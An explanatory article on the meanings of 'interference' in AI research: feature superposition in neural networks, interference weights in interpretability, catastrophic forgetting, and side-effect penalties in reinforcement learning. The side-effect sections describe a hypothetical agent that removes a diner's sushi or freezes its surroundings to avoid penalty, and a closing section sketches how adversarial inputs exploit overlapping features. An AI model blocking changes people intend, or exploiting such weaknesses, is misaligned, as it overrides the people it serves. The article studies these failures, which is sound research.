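# "Interference" in AI alignment: overlapping features in neural networks and agents that block change

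## What does "interference" mean in AI research, and where do its meanings come from?

"Interference" has two unrelated technical meanings in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, feature interference is the error that occurs when two properties of the input share space in the network and one distorts the reading of the other. If a network stores "this text is in French" and "this text contains computer code" in a single number, a French programming tutorial can make it lose both. In research on side effects, interference occurs when an agent blocks a change that would have happened without the agent, because doing so lowers its penalty for side effects. For example, a robot in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant interferes if it takes a dish off the belt before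 a diner can eat it, just to keep the world as it was.

Neither meaning derives from the other. An older term, "catastrophic interference", refers to a network's loss of earlier learning when it trains on something new. Many researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting". It is similar enough to the first meaning to cause confusion.

### Features that share a dimension

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of $m$ numbers is a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, treat a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in that space. If feature 1 has the direction $W_1$ and is active with strength $x_1$, feature 2 has $W_2$ and $x_2$, and so on, then the layer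 holds the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

The simplest readout for recovering $x_1$ from that sum is the dot product of the activations with $W_1$. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this returns exactly $x_1$, since every other term contributes zero.

But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. When a network stores more than $m$ features, which is called superposition, some of their directions have to overlap. The readout for one feature then picks up a little of the other active features, and this effect is called feature interference.

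The smallest case is two features in one dimension. If French points to $+1$ and code to $-1$, the layer holds the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$. On an ordinary French text, $h = 1$. The readout for French is 1, which is right, but the readout for code is $-1$ when it should be 0. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, corrects this error completely. It can't correct the error on a French programming tutorial, where both features are active and cancel, so $h$ and both readouts are 0.

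How much this hurts depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. If each of the two features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, they are active together on one input in ten thousand. A network may do better to accept those rare failures than to drop one of the features.

### Agents that stop things from happening

The other sense comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by acting. At each step, the agent takes an action in its environment and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

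Designers leave things out of the rewards they specify. If a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room and a vase stands on the shortest path, the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a post about research at DeepMind, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it. When a cooking robot breaks eggs for an omelette, that is not a side effect, because the task requires it.

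Nobody can list every vase in advance, so researchers have looked for a general side-effect penalty to subtract from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, give the agent at each step $t$ a total of

$$r_t - \beta\, d(S_t; S'_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the task, $S_t$ is the current state of the environment, $S'_t$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ is a formula for how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference weighs.

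Two states can differ for reasons other than the agent's actions. Suppose the baseline is the agent's starting state, with the sushi still on the belt. Once a diner eats it, the world permanently differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every later step. The agent can avoid this penalty by removing the dish first, even though doing so earns no task reward.

The word "interference" covers two different kinds of failure. Feature interference is an error in which the network reads a wrong value. But the agent with the sushi may be following the best possible policy for its reward, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the penalty.

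### Catastrophic interference

The oldest of the three uses came into neural network research from the psychology of memory. In 1893 John Bergström used the phrase "interference of associations" to describe how an old habit gets in the way of a new one. Psychologists later also studied the reverse, where new learning damages old, and called it retroactive interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a standard experiment on this effect, published by Barnes and Underwood in 1959. Their subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually.

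In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that interference could be far worse in a neural network. Their network did simple sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt it in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* and reported that it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units in the middle and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own 12 input units, and the last four coded the operation.

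McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after a second. French reports that it fell to 20% within the first five passes and 1% after another five, with no correct answers by the fifteenth. The network was able to hold all these sums at once, because it learned them all when the training mixed single-digit additions in random order.

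This happens because one set of weights, the strengths of the connections between units, stores everything the network knows. The network represents each digit by activating three neighbouring units, and digits that differ by one share two of them, so 1+3 and 2+3 have five of their six active digit units in common. Training the network to answer 5 for 2+3 changes the weights leading out of those units, which are largely the weights that had produced the answer 4 for 1+3. While 1+3 still comes up in training, a wrong answer to it pushes the weights back, but once the ones sums are removed, nothing corrects the change. French notes that this same sharing of weights also lets a network generalise to new inputs.

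Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the old knowledge was really gone. They replicated the collapse with 16 sums in each set and no sum in both. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct ones sums fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained such networks on the ones together with a new set of threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Over the first 25 passes, the network also relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which a control run had shown to be no harder than the ones. The weights therefore still held something useful about the ones, so "erased" seems too strong a word for this case. Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the collapse on the rigid training schedule, in which the network never went back over old material.

 

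"Erased" is too strong a word for what happened in their networks. French reports that later work found other cases in which the forgetting was more severe and quick relearning did not recover the old material.

French himself proposed one of the classic remedies in 1991. "Activation sharpening" adds a training step that slightly raises the activity of the busiest hidden units and lowers that of the rest. Each input then uses only a few hidden units, so different inputs share fewer of them and new learning disturbs less of the old. This reduced forgetting considerably, as long as the network did not have too many patterns to learn. The problem persisted in deep learning, where a well-known 2017 method, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

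French is concerned with two inputs using the same hidden units, whereas feature interference requires two feature directions that are not orthogonal. The two sound similar because both are described in terms of overlap and sparse activity. But inputs can share hidden units even when feature directions are orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can take part in representing every input while the network stores no more features than it has dimensions.

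The timing differs too. Catastrophic interference occurs between things a network learned at different times, and it does damage by changing the weights. Feature interference occurs between features that are active on the same input. Freezing the weights after training therefore prevents catastrophic interference but has no effect on feature interference.

### How the alignment senses got their names

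Elhage and colleagues introduce "interference" in quotation marks, at one point next to "noise", which suggests that they had in mind the everyday sense of one signal disturbing another. They also compare it with a quantity from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a mostly-zero signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. That quantity is coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions:

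$$\max_{i\neq j} |W_i\cdot W_j|.$$

Their measure of interference in a linear model adds up the squares of all the overlaps instead:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} |W_i\cdot W_j|^2.$$

Three directions of length 1, spread evenly around a plane, show the difference. Each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so the coherence is $\tfrac12$, and the sum over the six ordered pairs is 1.5. Put a second such trio in a separate plane at right angles to the first, and the coherence stays at $\tfrac12$ while the sum doubles to 3. Coherence records only the worst pair. (Both quantities describe the directions themselves. The error on a particular input also depends on which features are active.)

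Interference by agents was first called "clinginess", a term Alex Turner used in June 2018. Turner proposed penalising an agent for any change that was not on a list of permitted ones, and noticed that such an agent would also have reason to stop other people from making changes. In the worst case, the agent's easiest course might be to put the objects around it into some kind of protective stasis. In a comment, Krakovna described clinginess as an incentive to interfere with irreversible processes. That description is slightly broader than Turner's term, since an irreversible process need not involve a person.

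The verb also appears in the post of 6 June 2018, where Krakovna explains that the agent is "not supposed to interfere" with the sushi. The first version of the relative reachability paper, from the same month, describes an incentive to "prevent" irreversible events. In the 2019 revision, which added "stepwise" to the title, Krakovna and colleagues made "interference" the name of one of several bad incentives. They list it beside offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, including wanted ones, and magnitude insensitivity, in which an agent is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

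| Sense | What interferes | With what | When | Cost or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature interference | Other active features with overlapping directions | The readout of a feature | On a single input | Cost: an error in the value read |
| Interference by an agent | An agent with a side-effect penalty | A change that would have happened without it | While the agent acts | Behaviour: the agent blocks the change |
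| Catastrophic interference | New learning | Earlier learning | During later training | Cost: a loss of earlier abilities |

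## Why do features in a neural network interfere, and when is the cost worth paying?

Features interfere when a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions. Storing the extra features is worthwhile only if they help the network more than the resulting errors hurt it, which depends mainly on how often features are active together and how the network reads their values back. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a toy model small enough to work out largely by hand.

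### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, independent of the rest, so a value of $S$ near 1 makes the features sparse. The model compresses $x$ into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, where column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. It then uses the same matrix, transposed, to reconstruct the input:

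$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature, its bias. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by how much each feature matters (its importance $I_i$):

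$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

To find out what the ReLU contributes, Elhage and colleagues also looked at a linear model, which leaves it out. They adapted a known result about linear networks (it assumes bell-curve inputs rather than sparse ones) to show that the linear loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum, called "feature benefit", shrinks as the model represents more features at full length. The second sum, interference, grows as the features' directions overlap.

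A linear model never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions, because the added interference at least cancels the gain. Take two equally important features in one dimension, with weights $a$ and $c$. The loss is $1 + (1-a^2-c^2)^2$, which can't go below 1, and the model can reach 1 by keeping one feature and dropping the other. If one feature is more important, keeping only that one is strictly better than representing both.

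The ReLU changes this. Suppose the features are so sparse that only one is active at a time, and feature $i$ is active with value 1. The interference part of the loss is then

$$\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)^2.$$

If $W_i\cdot W_j$ is negative, the ReLU sets the false reading to zero, which is the correct output for an inactive feature. So negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time.

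Positive interference isn't free, and this is where a negative bias comes in. Put five unit-length directions at the corners of a pentagon. Each one has an overlap of $-0.81$ with the two far corners, which the ReLU handles, and $+0.31$ with its two neighbours, which it doesn't. A bias of $-0.31$ cancels the false readings on the neighbours, but it also pulls the reading of the active feature down from 1 to 0.69. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out that scaling up the weights and the bias together can compensate. In the pentagon, that means multiplying the bias by 1.45 and every direction by 1.20. A fully active feature then reads exactly 1 again, though one at half strength reads only 0.28. The bias works best for features that are either on or off. (For a feature that the model drops, the bias has a different job: it is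 positive, and sets the output to the feature's average value.)

### Two features in one dimension

The example of French and code features sharing a single number illustrates when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. In the toy model's notation, $W = [1, -1]$ and $h = x_1 - x_2$.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare this with giving the whole dimension to French and always reading code as 0. Dropping code gives a squared error of 1 whenever code is present, so the average error is $p$. Sharing fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature then has a squared error of 1, so the average error is $2p^2$. Sharing has the lower average error when $2p^2 < p$, or $p < \tfrac12$.

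At $p = 0.05$, dropping a feature gives an error of 0.05, and sharing gives 0.005. At $p = 0.6$, dropping gives 0.6 and sharing gives 0.72. Shi and colleagues caution that the exact threshold depends on which two readouts are compared. If the model outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0, the error from dropping falls to $p(1-p)$, and the same sharing scheme gives a lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

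Without the ReLU, sparsity stops helping. The best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $h$ explains a share of its variance equal to their squared correlation:

$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12.$$

The $p$ cancels, so a linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to predict it. A mediocre score doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is missing, since a nonlinear readout might recover it almost perfectly.

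### Three features in a plane

Three unit-length directions at 120° to each other have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$ between each pair. If only one feature is active, with strength $t$, the raw readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is exact at every strength.

If all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero. The layer's activations are then the same as when no feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

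If only two features are active, each with strength 1, both read $\tfrac12$, but their point in the plane still determines their true strengths. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point, but salmon needs all three components. If every colour uses at most two, each point corresponds to exactly one colour. A better readout could therefore correct the halved readings, but no readout can recover the strengths when all three features are active.

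### What training produced

Training can produce these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained the model to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

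"Toy Models of Superposition" tests when a model will store two features in one dimension. The experiment varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and also varied how often the features were active. The trained models ignored the second feature (weights $[1,0]$), gave it the dimension to itself ($[0,1]$), or stored both features in the dimension ($[1,-1]$), and the changes between these outcomes looked sharp. The paper's explanation is that each solution has its own loss, and the best solution switches abruptly where two of the losses cross.

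Two comments published with the paper qualify these results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without a bias exactly and found that some of the changes are smooth. Another solution, with both weights near 0.71, exists when the features are often active and both are important. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiments and found that the boundaries look quite different when other functions replace the ReLU. The three outcomes therefore seem robust, but the boundaries between them depend on the set-up.

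With many features, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each one gets. Their measure, feature dimensionality, divides a direction's squared overlap with itself by the total of its squared overlaps with all the directions, its own included:

$$D_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. When two features point in opposite directions, each has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$. In a triangle, each has $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and in a pentagon, each has $\tfrac25$.

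They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The values of $D_i$ clustered at these fractions, as well as at $\tfrac34$ for tetrahedra and $\tfrac38$ for square antiprisms (two squares, one twisted above the other). Larger arrangements tended to split into smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposite pair, and the two groups don't interfere with each other.

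In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the tidy fractions. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, they found that the features' dimensionalities added up to roughly $m$, the maximum possible. They then proved that if the total is exactly $m$, the features must divide into groups at right angles to each other, each spread evenly over its own subspace. Triangles, pentagons and the other observed shapes fit this description. However, they have checked only in toy models that the total comes close to $m$.

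### How much overlap is unavoidable

However the model arranges its features, there is a limit to how little they can overlap. For any $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d > m$,

$$\sum_{i\neq j} (W_i\cdot W_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, the matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are non-zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared dot products. This sum is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, which gives $d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ contributed by the diagonal gives the bound.

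The pentagon meets the bound exactly. The formula gives $5\times 3/2 = 7.5$. Each feature has a squared overlap of 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and 0.655 with each of the two far corners, which adds up to 1.5 per feature and 7.5 for all five.

What this overlap costs depends on the readout:

- If the model reads each feature along its own direction without a ReLU, and the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is the full 7.5.
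- The best linear readout brings it down to $d - m = 3$, in this case just by scaling every reading down to two fifths. That is also the cost of dropping three of the five features, so sharing still gains nothing.
- With a ReLU and one active feature, only the positive overlaps matter. They account for about an eighth of the 7.5, and a negative bias can remove even those.

Suppose a larger layer has 10,000 dimensions and holds a million features, spread as evenly as possible. By the bound, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all the others add up to 99. If one feature in ten thousand is active at a time, and positive and negative overlaps balance, the interference on a reading is typically about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. If one in a hundred is active, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal.

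Ivanitskiy and colleagues have proved limits of this kind for on-off features and the toy model's own readout. With suitably spread directions, the readout correctly identifies the active features on nearly all inputs as long as their number stays below the order of $m/\log d$. Guaranteeing this on every input lowers the limit to the order of $\sqrt m$. Limits differ for other readouts. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that handles every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of $h$ need a width of only about $k\log(d/k)$, but they do far more computation than one layer of a network.

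### When interference helps

In the cases so far, interference only harms a network, and the best the network can do is avoid it. That follows partly from the assumption that features are independent, but real features aren't. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

Elhage and colleagues tested some correlated features. Their models stored features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there wasn't. When space was tighter still, the models merged the pair into one direction. Features that never occur together ended up pointing in opposite directions, which makes sense because such features can't cause the failure in the two-feature example.

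Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, a model could store both in one dimension with weights of 0.71. When both are present, $h$ would be 1.41, and the model would recover a value of 1 for each word without a ReLU. Half of that value would come from the word itself and half from its partner's interference.

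Such a solution also needs smaller weights. The squared weights here add up to 1, compared with 2 for the opposite pair. In general, Prieto and colleagues show that the total is about $m$ when the model uses correlations this way and about $d$ when it uses the ReLU to filter out interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the solution that uses correlations.

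They tested this on real text by training the same kind of model to compress lists of which words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, occur in Wikipedia passages. Words related in meaning formed clusters under severe compression (200 dimensions). The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on the December side, and a linear readout explained 98% of their variance even though no two months were at right angles.

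The clearest case is "Beatles". When it was the only word in the input, the model hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the model explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing it. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed false positives in passages about similar subjects that never used the word.

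This seems only to shift part of the harm elsewhere. A model that relies on context reads a word well where it usually occurs and badly where it doesn't, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit weakens when new data has different correlations. Not every word worked this way, either. In one model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. Still, their results show that not every overlap between features is noise.

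Ivanov and colleagues call interference incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely occur together. They call it structural when the overlap reflects a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. In their illustration, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle on a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane.

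The shape alone doesn't show which kind of arrangement it is. The toy model produces triangles and opposite pairs from unrelated features. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This check misses some cases, because a network trained on modular (clock-style) addition arranges numbers in a circle even though its data has no such correlations. The circle represents the sines and cosines the network computes with and isn't a product of superposition.

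### Doubts about the toy model

The toy model shows that a trained network can store more features than it has dimensions, and why this can be worthwhile. Other groups, including researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, reproduced the basic results. But the toy model's designers chose its features, made them sparse, and in most experiments made them independent. The model only has to copy its input, and it must read each feature along the same direction that stores it. A real network's features are unknown, and the network computes new things from them rather than only copying them.

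Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that some of the geometry seems "too elegant to be true". They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes and how they form during training. Two of them later added that the shapes are cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space and when training runs longer.

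Their evidence from real networks was indirect. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in one image classifier such neurons are more common in later layers, where features are plausibly rarer. This fits the toy model but isn't strong support for it, because such neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues review work in which random starting weights produced them even though the network had enough dimensions to give every feature its own dimension.

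## How does interference affect attempts to understand trained networks?

Researchers don't know in advance what features a trained network has, so they have to estimate the features from activations that mix many overlapping directions. Even identifying every feature correctly doesn't remove interference from the network's connections, because the connections between overlapping features overlap too.

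### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. From the activations $h$, the autoencoder computes a strength $z_i$ for each direction $D_i$ and then adds the directions up:

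$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i D_i.$$

Training chooses the directions $D_i$, the readout vectors $u_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\|D_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The list has far more directions than $h$ has dimensions, so there are many ways to write $h$ as a sum, and the penalty favours those that use few directions. The vector that reads a feature ($u_i$) can differ from the one that stores it ($D_i$), so $u_i$ can tilt away from overlapping neighbours. A negative $b_i$ removes small false readings, as in the toy model.

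The three lists had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token (a word or piece of a word), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. But about 65% of the directions in the longest list were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

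An autoencoder that reconstructs a network's activations well may not have found the directions the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a test of autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Interference weights

Even if an autoencoder has found exactly the right features in two successive layers, researchers still need to know how strongly each feature in the first layer drives each feature in the second to explain what the network computes. They calculate these connections from a smaller matrix of weights between the two layers' dimensions, because the network has no separate weight for each pair of features. Since the feature directions overlap, the calculation gives non-zero connections even between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call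 these connections between unrelated features interference weights in an Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

They reuse the 2022 toy model but treat it as a tiny network whose task is to connect each feature to itself. The connections are the entries of $U = W^\top W$, the matrix of dot products between feature directions. For three features spread evenly around a plane,

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

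The three 1s do the work. The six other entries exist only because the features share a plane.

In their basic experiment, Olah and colleagues put 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, into 20 dimensions. This gives 100 connections from a feature to itself and 9,900 between different features. If every feature direction had length 1, the lower bound on overlap means the 9,900 would have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. They stopped training early because that made the result look more like what they had seen in a language model.

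The model was trained a second time from a different random start, and each connection was compared across the two runs. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while an interference weight's value in one run was unrelated to its value in the other. When training was run to completion, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still didn't, although they had become more structured. This makes sense because the task determines which connections are useful, but chance largely determines which unrelated features overlap.

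A more direct test is to set one connection's weight to zero and measure how much the loss rises. Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if the loss rose by more than 0.0001. They also considered defining interference as the difference between the observed weight and the one the network would learn if it had room for every feature. The two definitions can give different results, for example when a network short of room never learned a connection that a larger one would have.

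In the basic model, discarding small weights would remove most of the interference. This fails in general because useful connections can also be small. A second model had the harder task of computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v)$ for a random, mostly-zero matrix $A$, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The useful connections in $A$ vary in strength between 0 and 1, so a useful connection of 0.1 is smaller than an interference weight of 0.2. Any cut-off that removes that interference weight also removes the useful connection.

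These patterns match earlier findings from a small language model. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model and calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the probability of each possible next token. Olah and colleagues report that the output weights for a feature that responds to Hebrew have a spread resembling that in their basic model. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the apparent real and interference weights overlapped in size. A comparison of two separately trained models also looked much like the comparison of the two toy runs. This evidence rests on resemblance, because nobody knows which connections ought to be there in a language model.

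Testing every connection in a large model is impractical. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ possible connections between them, and each test requires measuring the loss again. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation to distinguish real weights from interference, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. These measures were much better at keeping the few weights with the largest effects than at finding every real weight.

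They think interference weights may be the main bottleneck for understanding a network as a whole. Explaining a single output is easier because only a few features are active and researchers can trace what those did, interference included. A general account has to separate the connections that matter from the rest. They hold all of this with low confidence and ask readers to treat it like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Lindsey (2026) has since reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less weight on fully understanding a network's mechanisms and more on work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

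Olah and colleagues also think it quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, since these are essentially noise that training did not favor, but they aren't fully convinced. An interference weight still affects the output, and someone who wants to make a network fail could exploit it.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes a wider layer than storing them does. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can store $d$ on-off features in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that some computations on those features need a width of at least order $\sqrt{d\log d}$.

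One of their examples is a network that maps each input feature to its own output feature, as a table matching every capital city to its country does. With $d$ features, there are $d!$ ways to pair inputs with outputs, so specifying one pairing takes about $d\log_2 d$ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m^2$ must be at least on the order of $d\log d$. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, storing the features takes about 20 dimensions, while computing the table takes about 4,500.

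Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width on the order of $\sqrt d\,\log d$. The limit applies to a design that must be able to hold any such table, so a particular table with a regular pattern could need much less.

A construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues review, shows how neurons can share the work of detecting when two features are both active. Each neuron receives a random subset of on-off features and has a bias of $-1$, so it activates only when at least two of its features are active. To check a particular pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, but averaging keeps the error small. However, when the input features don't overlap, the width that guarantees this result grows with the eighth power of $\log d$, where $d$ is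 the number of features. For a million features, that factor is about 25 billion, using base-2 logarithms.

One small model has led to a dispute about whether training finds such solutions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. The naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the rest. The trained network achieved a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, which should depend more on sparsity than this solution seemed to.

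Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to something else. The network first places its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection carries them past the neurons to the output. The random directions overlap slightly, so the skip connection mixes the inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to asking the neurons to fit

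$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ comes from those overlaps. When they removed $M$, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared, even if they took a network that had trained with $M$ and continued its training without it. The neurons' weights were also concentrated in the 50 directions where $M$ was strongest. A solution built from $M$ alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses, though not the trained network's full performance. The original network therefore seems to have gained mostly by handling interference between its inputs.

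Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who also worked on the paper by Bhagat and colleagues, reached a different result with a modified network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the skip connection, which sets $M$ to zero. Training still produced the naive solution under the usual squared error, but it produced a solution that shared neurons when they raised the errors to the fourth power instead.

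The exponent applied to the errors can determine whether a network drops a feature or computes both imperfectly. Suppose a network can either compute one of two features perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, which favours dropping a feature. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and about 0.82, which favours sharing.

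In the solution with fourth powers, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. The naive solution's loss was 28 times as high. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also moved the activity that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output then switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition, although its outputs were only about 81% of their correct size. The two papers are compatible, since the first is about the original model and the second is about a model with a different architecture and loss.

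Sharing neurons can also reduce accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a network with 8 neurons to check whether at least one of eight groups of four conditions was fully satisfied. It was right 78.7% of the time. They then split every neuron in two, divided its incoming weights between the halves, and pruned the network to keep the total number of weights the same. After further training, which the original network also received, accuracy was 99.4% when the split kept each group together and 88.7% when it was random.

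### Does interference cause adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Interference may explain why such small changes work. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the small overlaps between features do little harm. But an attacker can slightly change many features at once, choosing the changes so that their interference adds up in the same reading.

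In the earlier example of a million features in 10,000 dimensions, one feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to 99. If an attacker changes the other features in proportion to their overlaps with that feature, and the total change has length $\eta$, a linear readout of that feature shifts by $\sqrt{99}\,\eta$. This is about ten times the shift from changing that feature alone by $\eta$.

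In the 2022 toy model, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, when attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Shi and colleagues report that Gorton and Lewis (2025) found, in other toy models, a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension. Training the models to resist attacks lowered that estimate.

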